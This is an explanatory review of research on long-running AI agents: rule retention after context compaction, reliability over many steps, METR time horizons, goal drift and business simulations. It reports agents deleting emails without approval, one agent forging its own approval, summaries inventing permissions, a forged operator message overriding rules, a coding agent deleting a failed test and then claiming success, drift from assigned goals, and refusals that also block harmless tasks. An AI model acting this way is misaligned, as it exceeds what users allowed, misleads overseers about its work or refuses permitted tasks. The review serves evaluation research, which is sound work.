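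Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, studied how input length affects an agent's refusals. They gave four models harmful tasks and harmless versions of the same tasks, with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with the most padding. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding. With padding, its refusal rate fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but fell by half according to the results section.

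The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals does not show that it became safer, because its score on the harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals. Ordinary prose used as padding reduced GPT-4.1-nano's performance less than random tokens did, and descriptions of other tasks reduced it the most, so the number of tokens alone does not predict the effect of a longer input. All four models date from 2025, so the lengths at which they failed probably do not apply to current models.

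*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) examines how well agents follow rules that remain in the context. Agents read a policy with eight formatting rules at the start of a software debugging session, and a later message asked for a long report. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included a required incident number every time. Gamage concludes that agents break prohibitions more often as a session gets longer but keep following requirements. One possible reason is that each reply containing the incident number gives the model an example to copy, whereas a reply without bullet points does not remind it of the ban.

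The results varied between models. Mistral Large 3 also began to ignore a ban on code blocks, but it obeyed the other three prohibitions at least 87% of the time at every depth. Qwen 3.5 often left out a required closing tag even at turn 5, so models do not always follow requirements. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only two of 363 trials. The evidence is also narrower than the conclusion, because every rule in the test concerned formatting. Gamage did not test whether models stop obeying bans on revealing passwords or deleting files in the same way.

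These findings conflict with Chen's. None of Chen's agents broke a rule that was still in the context, and Chen ruled out length as the cause of GLM-5.1's violations because the model obeyed the rule in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. Length may explain part of the conflict, since that history is short and Gamage's sessions reached about 35,000 tokens. But it cannot explain all of it, because Mistral Large 3 was already using forbidden bullet points in more than a quarter of its reports when the context averaged about 2,600 tokens. The type of rule probably matters too. Chen's rules each forbade a specific action that the user then requested, and the request may have drawn the model's attention to the rule. To obey a ban on bullet points, a model has to suppress a habit throughout a long answer.

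*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to settling the question because it tests rules about actions in both short and long histories. In one scenario, an agent cleans an inbox under a rule that it must get approval before deleting anything. After a stretch of unrelated conversation, the user asks it to resume. The researchers varied the length of the history and whether the user restated the rule. The table shows how often the agent completed the task but broke the rule.

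| Model | Short history, rule restated | Short history, rule not restated | Long history, rule restated | Long history, rule not restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |

For GPT-5.5, violations rose about twelvefold when the history was long and the rule was not repeated, though neither condition caused trouble alone. A test with a short history would therefore have found no benefit from repeating the rule. Chen's result of zero may not hold for long histories, even for rules about actions.

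Wang and colleagues provide a rough comparison of the effects of length and compaction. They tested gpt-oss-120b on six rules, using 100,000-token histories of agents' work and letting the model respond freely or call a tool. When the model had never received the rule, its behaviour happened to comply 28% of the time. With the rule at the start of the full history, it complied 73% of the time, and after compaction 32%. When they restated the rule after the summary, compliance was almost 100%. In this test, length lowered compliance by about 26 percentage points and compaction lowered it by about 41 more. These figures leave out responses that the judging model could not classify, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

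### Keeping rules through a compaction

The simplest remedy is to ask for the rules more explicitly in the summary prompt. In ordinary chats, this raised retention from 1% to 25% for one of Wang and colleagues' models and from 3% to 38% for another. It required almost no extra resources, but the summaries still omitted most of the rules.

Storing the rules separately works better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting instructions to a list. The scaffold kept the list outside the conversation and attached it to each new summary. The list captured 90 to 95% of the rules in the three kinds of history, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93 to 96%. The small model processed 100,000 tokens of conversation in at most 13 seconds.

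The method would miss a rule in a policy file like the one in Gamage's test, because the small model reads only what the user writes. The model was least reliable for rules about actions, such as asking before sending an email, and missed about 12% of them. The published procedure adds new rules and skips duplicates, but it doesn't describe a step for deleting rules the user has withdrawn.

Chen tested a similar remedy, in which the scaffold protects the rule from compaction and reinserts its exact words after each summary. This brought violations back to zero in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. The agents still completed 99% of permitted requests, so the reminder did not make them overcautious. But the remedy requires a rule that someone can put into words for the scaffold to copy. A forged operator message cancelling the rule led to violations in 17% of cases, and telling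 the model that nothing in the conversation could override the rule only reduced that rate to 10%.

Developers can also put a rule in the system prompt if their scaffold does not compact it. Chen found no increase in violations for rules stored there, compared with an increase of 50 percentage points for the same rules in a user's message. This works for rules the developer knows in advance, but not for an instruction a user gives halfway through a job.

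Repeating an instruction after compaction does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. When Wang and colleagues did this in the inbox test, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 in 100 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. In another, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. The summaries may have contributed to the remaining deletions, because some already described deletion as the task.

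A summary can also include permissions that the agent does not have. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, compared two small models' summaries with a record of what the agents were allowed to do. At least 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's included an approval that had never been given or had been withdrawn. In another test, adding the true permissions to a summary only partly overrode a false approval that Chu had planted. A scaffold that restores rules may therefore also need to find and remove statements that contradict them.

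Compacting earlier preserves more rules each time because the history is shorter, but it also means compacting more often. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes how a lower threshold keeps the context small but interrupts the agent more and risks losing information. If a scaffold compacts after every 10,000 tokens of new material, and each compaction has an independent 90% chance of keeping a rule, the chance that the rule survives all ten compactions over 100,000 tokens is 0.9^10, or 35%. This is no better than the 36% that gpt-oss-120b achieved with one compaction at 100,000 tokens. Violations by Chen's agents also rose with repeated compaction, from zero to 78% over four rounds.

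The remaining option is to check each action before the scaffold carries it out. Shen and colleagues combined stored rules with a program that does this. If the agent tries to delete an email without the required approval, the program can ask for approval or block the deletion. GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions with both parts in place. The check can stop an agent from finishing legitimate work, and it fails if the system never recorded the rule. Developers can avoid the second problem for a fixed rule, such as "never delete without a click from the user", by building it into the delete tool, where no summary can remove it.

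## Why does success fall as a task needs more steps?

An agent that obeys every rule can still fail a long task, because each additional step is another chance to go wrong. Simple arithmetic shows how those chances combine and why a tiny difference in reliability matters so much over a long task. But real agents break the assumptions behind this arithmetic, and sometimes do better than it predicts as a result.

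### The per-step model

Suppose a task has H steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, the errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chances multiply, as in the earlier example of twenty steps at 95%, so the agent completes the whole task with probability p^H.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost never |
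| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. If p is the chance of getting each step right, the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of roughly 0.69/(1 − p) steps, which is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that AI progress can look slow on short benchmarks because improvements in per-step accuracy have a larger effect on longer tasks. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the success rate on a ten-step task by only nine percentage points. On a thousand-step task, the same improvement raises it from almost zero to more than a third.

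### What a ten-step test can show

Suppose an evaluator runs a ten-step test twenty times. An agent with 99.9% reliability per step has an 82% chance of completing all twenty runs. An agent with 99% reliability per step has a 13% chance, so a perfect score does not rule out the weaker agent. If the evaluator instead does fifty runs and allows at most one failure, the weaker agent still has about a 4% chance of passing, while the stronger one has about a 9% chance of failing.

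As a statistical rule of thumb, an evaluator who observes N independent steps without an error can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/N. Twenty flawless runs of ten steps make 200 steps, so the error rate could still be as high as 1.5% per step. At that rate, an agent would almost never finish a thousand-step task. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 steps without an error, or 300 flawless ten-step runs.

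In the per-step model, it doesn't matter whether those 3,000 steps come from three long runs or 300 short ones. An evaluator could therefore predict success on long tasks by running enough short tests, provided that step 900 of a long task is no harder than step 9 of a short one, and short tests cannot show whether it is.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a step becomes harder later in a task. To measure only how well models carry out a plan, they supplied the plan and all the facts it required. At each turn, the model had to look up numbers in a list and add them to a running total. Accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on, even for models that made almost no errors at the start.

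Part of the fall came from the models' own earlier mistakes. The researchers edited the history to contain more or fewer wrong answers, then measured accuracy at a later turn. Models made more errors when the history contained more of them. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

This effect matters in tasks that can tolerate some mistakes. It would not change the chance of a flawless run, because it starts only after the agent's first error. Suppose an agent sorts emails with a 1% error rate, which rises to 5% for the rest of the session after its first mistake. In a trial of 50 emails, it would make 0.9 mistakes on average, compared with 0.5 if the rate had stayed at 1%, a difference few evaluators would notice. With 1,000 emails, it would make about 46 mistakes instead of 10.

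### Checking and recovery

In many real tasks, an agent can find and fix its errors. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but catches 90% of those errors and redoes the step, about 0.1% of steps end in an uncorrected error. Its chance of finishing a thousand-step task rises from almost zero to 36%. Checking has to be thorough to have this effect, since an agent that catches only half its errors would still finish fewer than 1% of such tasks.

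The checks also have to come before the damage is permanent. An agent can rewrite a faulty function, but it may not be able to recover a deleted email or recall a message to a customer. Two agents with the same error rate can therefore succeed at very different rates on long tasks, depending on how many of their actions they can undo.

Short tests show little about how well an agent recovers from errors. At 99% accuracy per step, ten runs of a ten-step task contain about one error in total, so the evaluator sees only about one attempt at recovery. Planting errors deliberately, as Sinha and colleagues did in their edited histories, would let the evaluator see many more.

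### Making the same task longer

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's *intrinsic horizon* as the smallest number of effective actions needed to complete it, so an agent's detours do not count. In the paper's example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, from the first search to the checkout.

Their benchmark, HORIZON, makes tasks longer in two ways:

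- *Depth extension* inserts steps that the agent cannot skip. In a task on a computer's operating system, each extension typically adds one or two permission checks. In a database task, it may add two or three filtering operations.
- *Breadth extension* joins several independent tasks into one and adds the work of moving between them. A simulated robot that has stacked some cubes may have to check that they are still in place before it starts lining up spheres.

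The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs on over 700 tasks in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Their main comparison used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Success usually held steady or fell slowly over the first few extensions, then dropped sharply. Success on web tasks collapsed after very few extensions, while success on operating-system and database tasks lasted longer. Success on robot tasks fell steeply almost from the start. In every domain except robots, the gap between the two models narrowed once both had begun to fail.

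If p is constant, as the per-step model assumes, each added step removes the same fraction of the remaining success, so the largest loss in percentage points comes first. The study instead found a plateau followed by a sharp drop, which suggests that later steps were harder, that the agents became less reliable as they went on, or that a different cause of failure became dominant. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study plots success against the number of extensions, and one extension can add several actions.

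Apart from any effect of length, breadth extension lowers success because the agent must complete every task. An agent that completes each of several independent tasks 70% of the time will complete all of three such tasks 34% of the time and all of five 17% of the time, even if it starts each task with a fresh context. To show that combining the tasks lowered success further, an experimenter would have to compare the measured success rate with the product of the individual success rates.

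Wang, Bai and colleagues also sorted the failures into seven categories, three of which they consider rare in short tasks:

- *Catastrophic forgetting* means that the agent ignores an instruction still in its context. A shopping agent filtered for new products, then much later added a renewed one to the cart.
- *Memory limitation* means that the information is no longer available. An agent counting contributions to a project lost the early counts when they fell outside its context window.
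- *History error accumulation* means that one mistake corrupts later work. An agent built a database table that still included deleted records, and every later analysis used that table.

The database example violates the independence assumption, but this would not show up in a final score. The agent could carry out every later analysis correctly and still get every total wrong.

The researchers conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks grow. Their main chart does not show this directly, because it groups failures by domain and combines tasks of different lengths. Across all domains, 72.5% of failures involved the environment, the instructions, planning or accumulated errors. The other 27.5% involved false assumptions or one of the two kinds of memory failure, so memory failures were a minority. Another language model assigned most of the labels. It agreed well with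 a human annotator on 40 failed runs, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while two human annotators scored 0.61 with each other.

### More steps or more text?

A task with more steps usually produces more text, so a longer context could explain some of the decline. Mittal tried to separate the effect of more steps from that of longer context with the synthetic exercises described earlier, which had between 2 and 32 operations. In the ordinary version, each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36%. When the agent had only a shortened history, each doubling cut them by about 50%. When it received all the operations in a single turn, each doubling cut them by about 33%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the ordinary version.

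Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. Shortening the agent's history made the decline steeper, when it should have helped if long histories were the main problem. But shortening it also removed some of the agent's earlier work, which could have done harm by itself. The single-turn version makes it unlikely that the back-and-forth of conversation caused the decline, but its text still grew with the number of operations. A cleaner test would keep the operations the same and vary the amount of irrelevant text around them.

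Most of the nine models date from 2024, and they include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so their rates of decline are weak evidence about current agents. The result is consistent with the padding experiments in the previous section, which found that long inputs can impair a model even when no steps are added. Those experiments used far more text than a chain of 32 short operations would usually produce. In practice, Mittal's test shows only that cutting an agent's history to save money can remove work that it still needs.

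### METR's time horizon

Counting steps is hard in open-ended work such as debugging, where one programmer may need ten actions and another a hundred. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the Berkeley research non-profit METR updates as it tests new models, measures task length in human time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes on tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours on such a task, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

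METR calls a task "long" only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas under HORIZON's breadth extension they would be one longer task. METR's typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only if you understand the earlier ones.

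Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR turns test results into a time horizon. The suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. For most of them, METR timed professionals, typically in about four attempts per task, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's value. METR then fitted a curve for each model:

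log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are fitted to the model's results. The curve assumes that the odds of success, P / (1 − P), shrink by the same factor each time the human time doubles. The time horizon, 2^(α/β), is the value of t at which P is one half.

Suppose the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, and the model has a two-hour time horizon. It would succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks, but only 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person a little over a minute. A two-hour time horizon is therefore a poor guide to which jobs someone can hand over without checking the results.

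Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results from 26 models without assuming this straight-line relation. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose almost as METR's curve assumes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Their more flexible curve also predicted results better on tasks they had left out of the fit.

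### Does an agent have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea behind the per-step model to METR's data. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would take to do the task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. This amount is the agent's half-life, and it equals the 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

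Ord found that this simple model fitted the data reasonably well, but he changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes a new analysis of METR's results that allowed the failure rate to rise or fall with the length of the task. It used a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive. If T is the 50% time horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is:

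P = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant and the formula gives Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task gets longer. The estimated k was below 1 for every AI model, and about 0.6 for most of them.

| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Success with a constant rate (k = 1) | Success with a falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| one tenth | 93% | 84% |
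| equal | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6% | 20% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6% |

Newer models had lower failure rates throughout, but k changed little. For humans, k was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would succeed more often on very long tasks and less often on very short ones.

A falling failure rate can be consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding that models become less accurate as they go on, because the two results come from different comparisons. Sinha and colleagues followed a model through one repetitive task, whereas the Weibull analysis compared success on tasks of different lengths. If some tasks are much easier for an agent than others, the failure rate can appear to fall even when it is constant within each task.

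Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right in half its tasks and 95% right in the other half. It would complete 79% of ten-step tasks, 46% of hundred-step tasks and 18% of thousand-step tasks. An evaluator who knew only the 79% would calculate a per-step success rate of 97.7% and predict that the agent would complete 10% of the hundred-step tasks and almost none of the thousand-step ones. These predictions are too low because they apply one average rate to every task, while most of the successful long tasks come from the easier half.

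METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that an agent's chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance had been 50% on every one of those tasks, it would have succeeded in all six of METR's usual runs on only about one task in 64. Much of the decline in success with length therefore comes from a growing share of tasks that the agent cannot do at all. An evaluator learns more by adding different tasks than by repeating one of these.

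The curves differ most for very reliable performance. Ord notes that the 99% time horizon is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, although both curves fit the existing data about equally well. METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### The edge of the task suite

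Estimating a time horizon also requires tasks hard enough for the agent to fail. If the agent solves most of the longest tasks available, its 50% point lies at or beyond the end of the data, and the estimate depends on the shape of the curve.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached that region in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, counted only 19 software tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. The human times for these long tasks were also less certain, because METR had estimated more of them than it had measured.

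On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. The result was good evidence that the model could do longer tasks than its predecessors, but not of how much longer. A hundred-hour project would have been outside the tested range.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November 2026, gives METR's current position. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the enlarged suite includes tasks estimated to take people much longer than the original ones. Citing The Information, Faisal writes that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks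 that take a person about a work week, and that the length of such tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models still fell short of people on open-ended work that required judgement.

The growth rate is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Someone forecasting the next few years of AI can largely ignore such errors, but they matter when deciding whether to give an agent an eight-hour job.

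An agent with a week-long horizon, or 40 working hours, would still fail about half of the tasks that take a person a week. If its odds of success again halve with each doubling of task length, it would complete 80% of ten-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes or less.

Success might stop falling at some length if people can divide larger projects into smaller ones. Cotra argues that someone debugging a program for an hour has to keep the whole problem in mind, while a team can split a month of software work into parts with a written plan and good records. If agents could do the same, a project ten times larger would need more pieces, but each piece could stay the same length. Every piece would still have to succeed, or someone would have to notice the failure and redo the piece. Cotra doubts the approach will work completely, because dividing a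 six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

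## Does an agent's conduct change over a long run?

An agent's conduct may change during a long run even if its instructions stay in its context. The agent could pursue a different aim, act less consistently, or break rules more often. In experiments, recent models have mostly kept to their aim over a few dozen steps, although some continued bad behaviour that was already in their history. Models' errors have been less consistent in longer runs. It is harder to tell whether agents become more likely to break rules, because a longer run will usually contain more broken rules even if the agent does not change.

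### Chances, obstacles and changed behaviour

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of short runs and 40% of long ones. There are three possible explanations:

- *More chances.* The risk at each step is the same, but a longer run has more steps.
- *More obstacles.* Harder tasks block the agent more often, for example with a failing test or a missing permission, and breaking a rule may be the easiest way past.
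- *Changed behaviour.* Late in a run, the agent responds differently to a situation than it would have done near the start.

In the following invented example, an agent breaks a rule only when something blocks its way. In a 50-step task it meets one obstacle, and it breaks the rule there 5% of the time. The table shows what might happen when the task grows to 500 steps.

| Task | Obstacles | Chance of breaking the rule at each obstacle | Breaches per 1,000 steps | Runs with at least one breach |
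|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 500 steps, more chances only | 10 | 5% | 1 | 40% |
| 500 steps, more frequent obstacles | 28 | 5% | 2.8 | 76% |
| 500 steps, changed behaviour | 10 | 5% at the first, 15% at the others | 2.8 | 78% |

The breach rate per run rises in all three long tasks, so it does not distinguish between the explanations. The rate per step is more informative. If it stays at one breach per 1,000 steps, the extra steps are enough to explain the increase. If it rises, another factor is contributing, but the agent has not necessarily changed, because more frequent obstacles can also raise the rate.

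An evaluator needs the rate per obstacle to tell those two apart. The cleanest test would put the same obstacle at step 20 in some runs and at step 400 in others. The obstacles have to be comparable, since an agent that has already failed at something nine times is in a different position from one that has just started.

Ending each run at its first breach can also distort the breach rate per step. Runs on the most tempting tasks end early, so later steps come mostly from safer tasks and the rate appears to fall. The same effect may have made Ord's failure rates appear to fall.

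Gamage's test of formatting rules comes close to measuring how often a model breaks a rule per opportunity. Mistral Large 3 used forbidden bullet points more often in later reports. Each report offered the same opportunity to break the rule, so extra chances cannot explain the increase. But using bullet points out of habit is very different from deciding to delete someone's email.

A rate per run is also hard to apply to longer runs. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 4,788 coding sessions from a public collection and found severe "overselling" in 1.8% of them, meaning that the agent seriously misrepresented how well its work had gone. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

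If every step carried the same risk, the chance of severe overselling in a 1,000-step session would be 84% if the measured sessions had 10 steps each, and 17% if they had 100. The rate was only 0.1% in 3,627 sessions from Transluce, the AI research group where Zhang works, perhaps because the users, tasks or models were different.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it by having an agent manage a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. A typical instruction was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step represented a quarter of a year, and the agent could buy and sell shares at each one. Some shares suited its goal and others suited a competing goal, such as profit, so the researchers could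 use its trades to measure drift instead of asking it about its goals.

They measured drift as the drop in the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, compared to when nothing pushed it the other way. A drop from 80% to 60% gives a drift score of 0.2. They ran each test 20 times with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

In one experiment, the agent spent 30 steps reading news and emails that favoured a competing goal but never told it to switch. When the prompt simply stated the agent's goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 if it was to make a profit. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that the assigned goal was its only one, nearly eliminated the drift.

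The strong prompt was less effective when the agent had to change course. In a second experiment, the agent had to pursue profit first in order to cut emissions later, then recognise when to switch back. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, but in the hardest version it did not sell quite all the shares it should have.

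Arike and colleagues then tested whether the length of the history caused the drift. They replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower for almost every model and rose only slightly as the message got longer. In another version, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless text. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that the agents were copying what they appeared to have done before. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

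This would also explain why the strong prompt succeeded in the first experiment. An agent that starts well can keep behaving well by repeating its earlier decisions, so a long history may make good conduct more stable. The history becomes a problem when the right action changes. A test that adds only filler text would therefore miss this kind of drift. To detect it, the evaluator would have to give the agent a long record of doing one thing and then require it to do another.

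### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With a strong prompt and ten runs of each simulation, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure to abandon the profit goal.

The newer models were less reliable when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. GPT-4o mini ran the first 30 steps, then another model continued from its history for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal. A scaffold that starts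 a job with a cheap model and hands it to a better one could have the same problem, even if the better model passes every test when it runs alone.

Length made some difference in the version that required a change of goal. When the models inherited a history with a 16-step first phase, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps. With a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 did. The longer history also contained twice as many examples of the old behaviour, so the difference could be due to length, copying, or both.

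Some of this drift may not have been a change of aim. The models often invested new money correctly but did not sell the old shares. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agent to use its whole budget. When they compared this prompt with a less explicit one, GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly only with the explicit version. An evaluator who used the vaguer prompt might have mistaken confusion about the instructions for a change of aim.

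The effect was weaker in a second simulation, in which agents decided the order of patients in an emergency department queue. They were told to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to prioritise the sickest. Most of the newer models followed the instruction over 45 steps, and most returned to it after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a portfolio.

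These results are good evidence that agents don't inevitably lose their aim over time. But 30 or 45 steps is short compared with the work people now give agents, and in both simulations the agent chose between two clearly opposed goals, so neither shows what happens after a thousand steps of messier work.

### Do errors become more random?

An agent can fail in the same way every time or in a different way on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these by splitting a model's error into two parts:

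error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much the results differ between attempts at the same task. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent.

For programming tasks, they applied this to the automatic tests that check an agent's code. If the code fails a test on every attempt, the error is 1 and the variance is 0, so the incoherence is 0%. If it passes half the time, the error is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the incoherence is 50%. If it passes 90% of the time, the error is 0.1 and the variance is 0.09, so the incoherence is 90%. High incoherence therefore indicates that an agent's failures are hard to predict, not how often they occur.

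The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those tasks were also harder, so length might not have been the cause.

Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same task. They split the attempts at each science question into a shorter and a longer half by reasoning length, and did the same for each programming task by number of actions. The longer half had more incoherent errors, although the two halves had similar average scores.

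This comparison removes differences between tasks but not between attempts. An attempt may be long because something went wrong early and the agent spent many steps trying to fix it. When the researchers gave the models larger reasoning budgets for the science questions, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. That counts against the idea that extra reasoning by itself makes errors random, though a larger budget may also give a model more chances to correct itself.

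Hägele and colleagues also averaged the answers from several attempts by o4-mini, which reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts. An agent cannot do this with most actions in the world, because choices such as deleting or keeping an email have no average.

They conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their main tests had known right answers, and they believe the models' training objectives suited those tests reasonably well. They warn that consistent errors could dominate where developers have specified the objective badly. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Within the Qwen3 family, consistency increased with model size on easy questions but tended to decrease on the hardest ones.

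If long runs do fail less predictably, evaluators need to repeat them more often than short ones. A fault that occurs every time will appear in the first long run, but one that occurs in 10% of long runs has a 59% chance of not appearing in any of five. Because long runs are expensive, evaluators may be tempted to do only a few.

### Running a business for months

Some researchers have tested agents over much longer periods by having them manage simulated businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a vending machine, which involves ordering stock and having it loaded. A run lasts roughly 2,000 messages, according to *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of online selling.

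Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent assumed its orders had arrived when they had not yet done so, and it failed to stock the machine as a result. It looked for a support team that did not exist, sent increasingly urgent emails, and declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging fees, it sent an emergency message about unauthorised charges.

The agent had stopped pursuing its original aim, but a false assumption and an obstacle it could not understand explain this at least as well as the length of the run. It was already searching for emergency contacts by message 190 of 1,076. This was an extreme run by a model from 2024, so it shows that such a collapse is possible but not how common it is in current agents.

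The developer, Andon Labs, has since released Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a full simulated year. *E-Commerce Bench* notes that it also adds suppliers who work against the agent. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, describes an "Arena" version in which several agents compete, each with its own machine. These changes make the simulation more like a real business, but they add obstacles as well as time, so if an agent behaved worse in the longer version, the obstacles alone might be the cause.

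Business simulations usually score an agent by how much money it makes, which is a poor measure of conduct. An agent that starts deceiving its suppliers halfway through a simulated year could finish with a higher balance than an honest one. To detect the change, an evaluator would have to compare what the agent did in similar negotiations early and late in the year.

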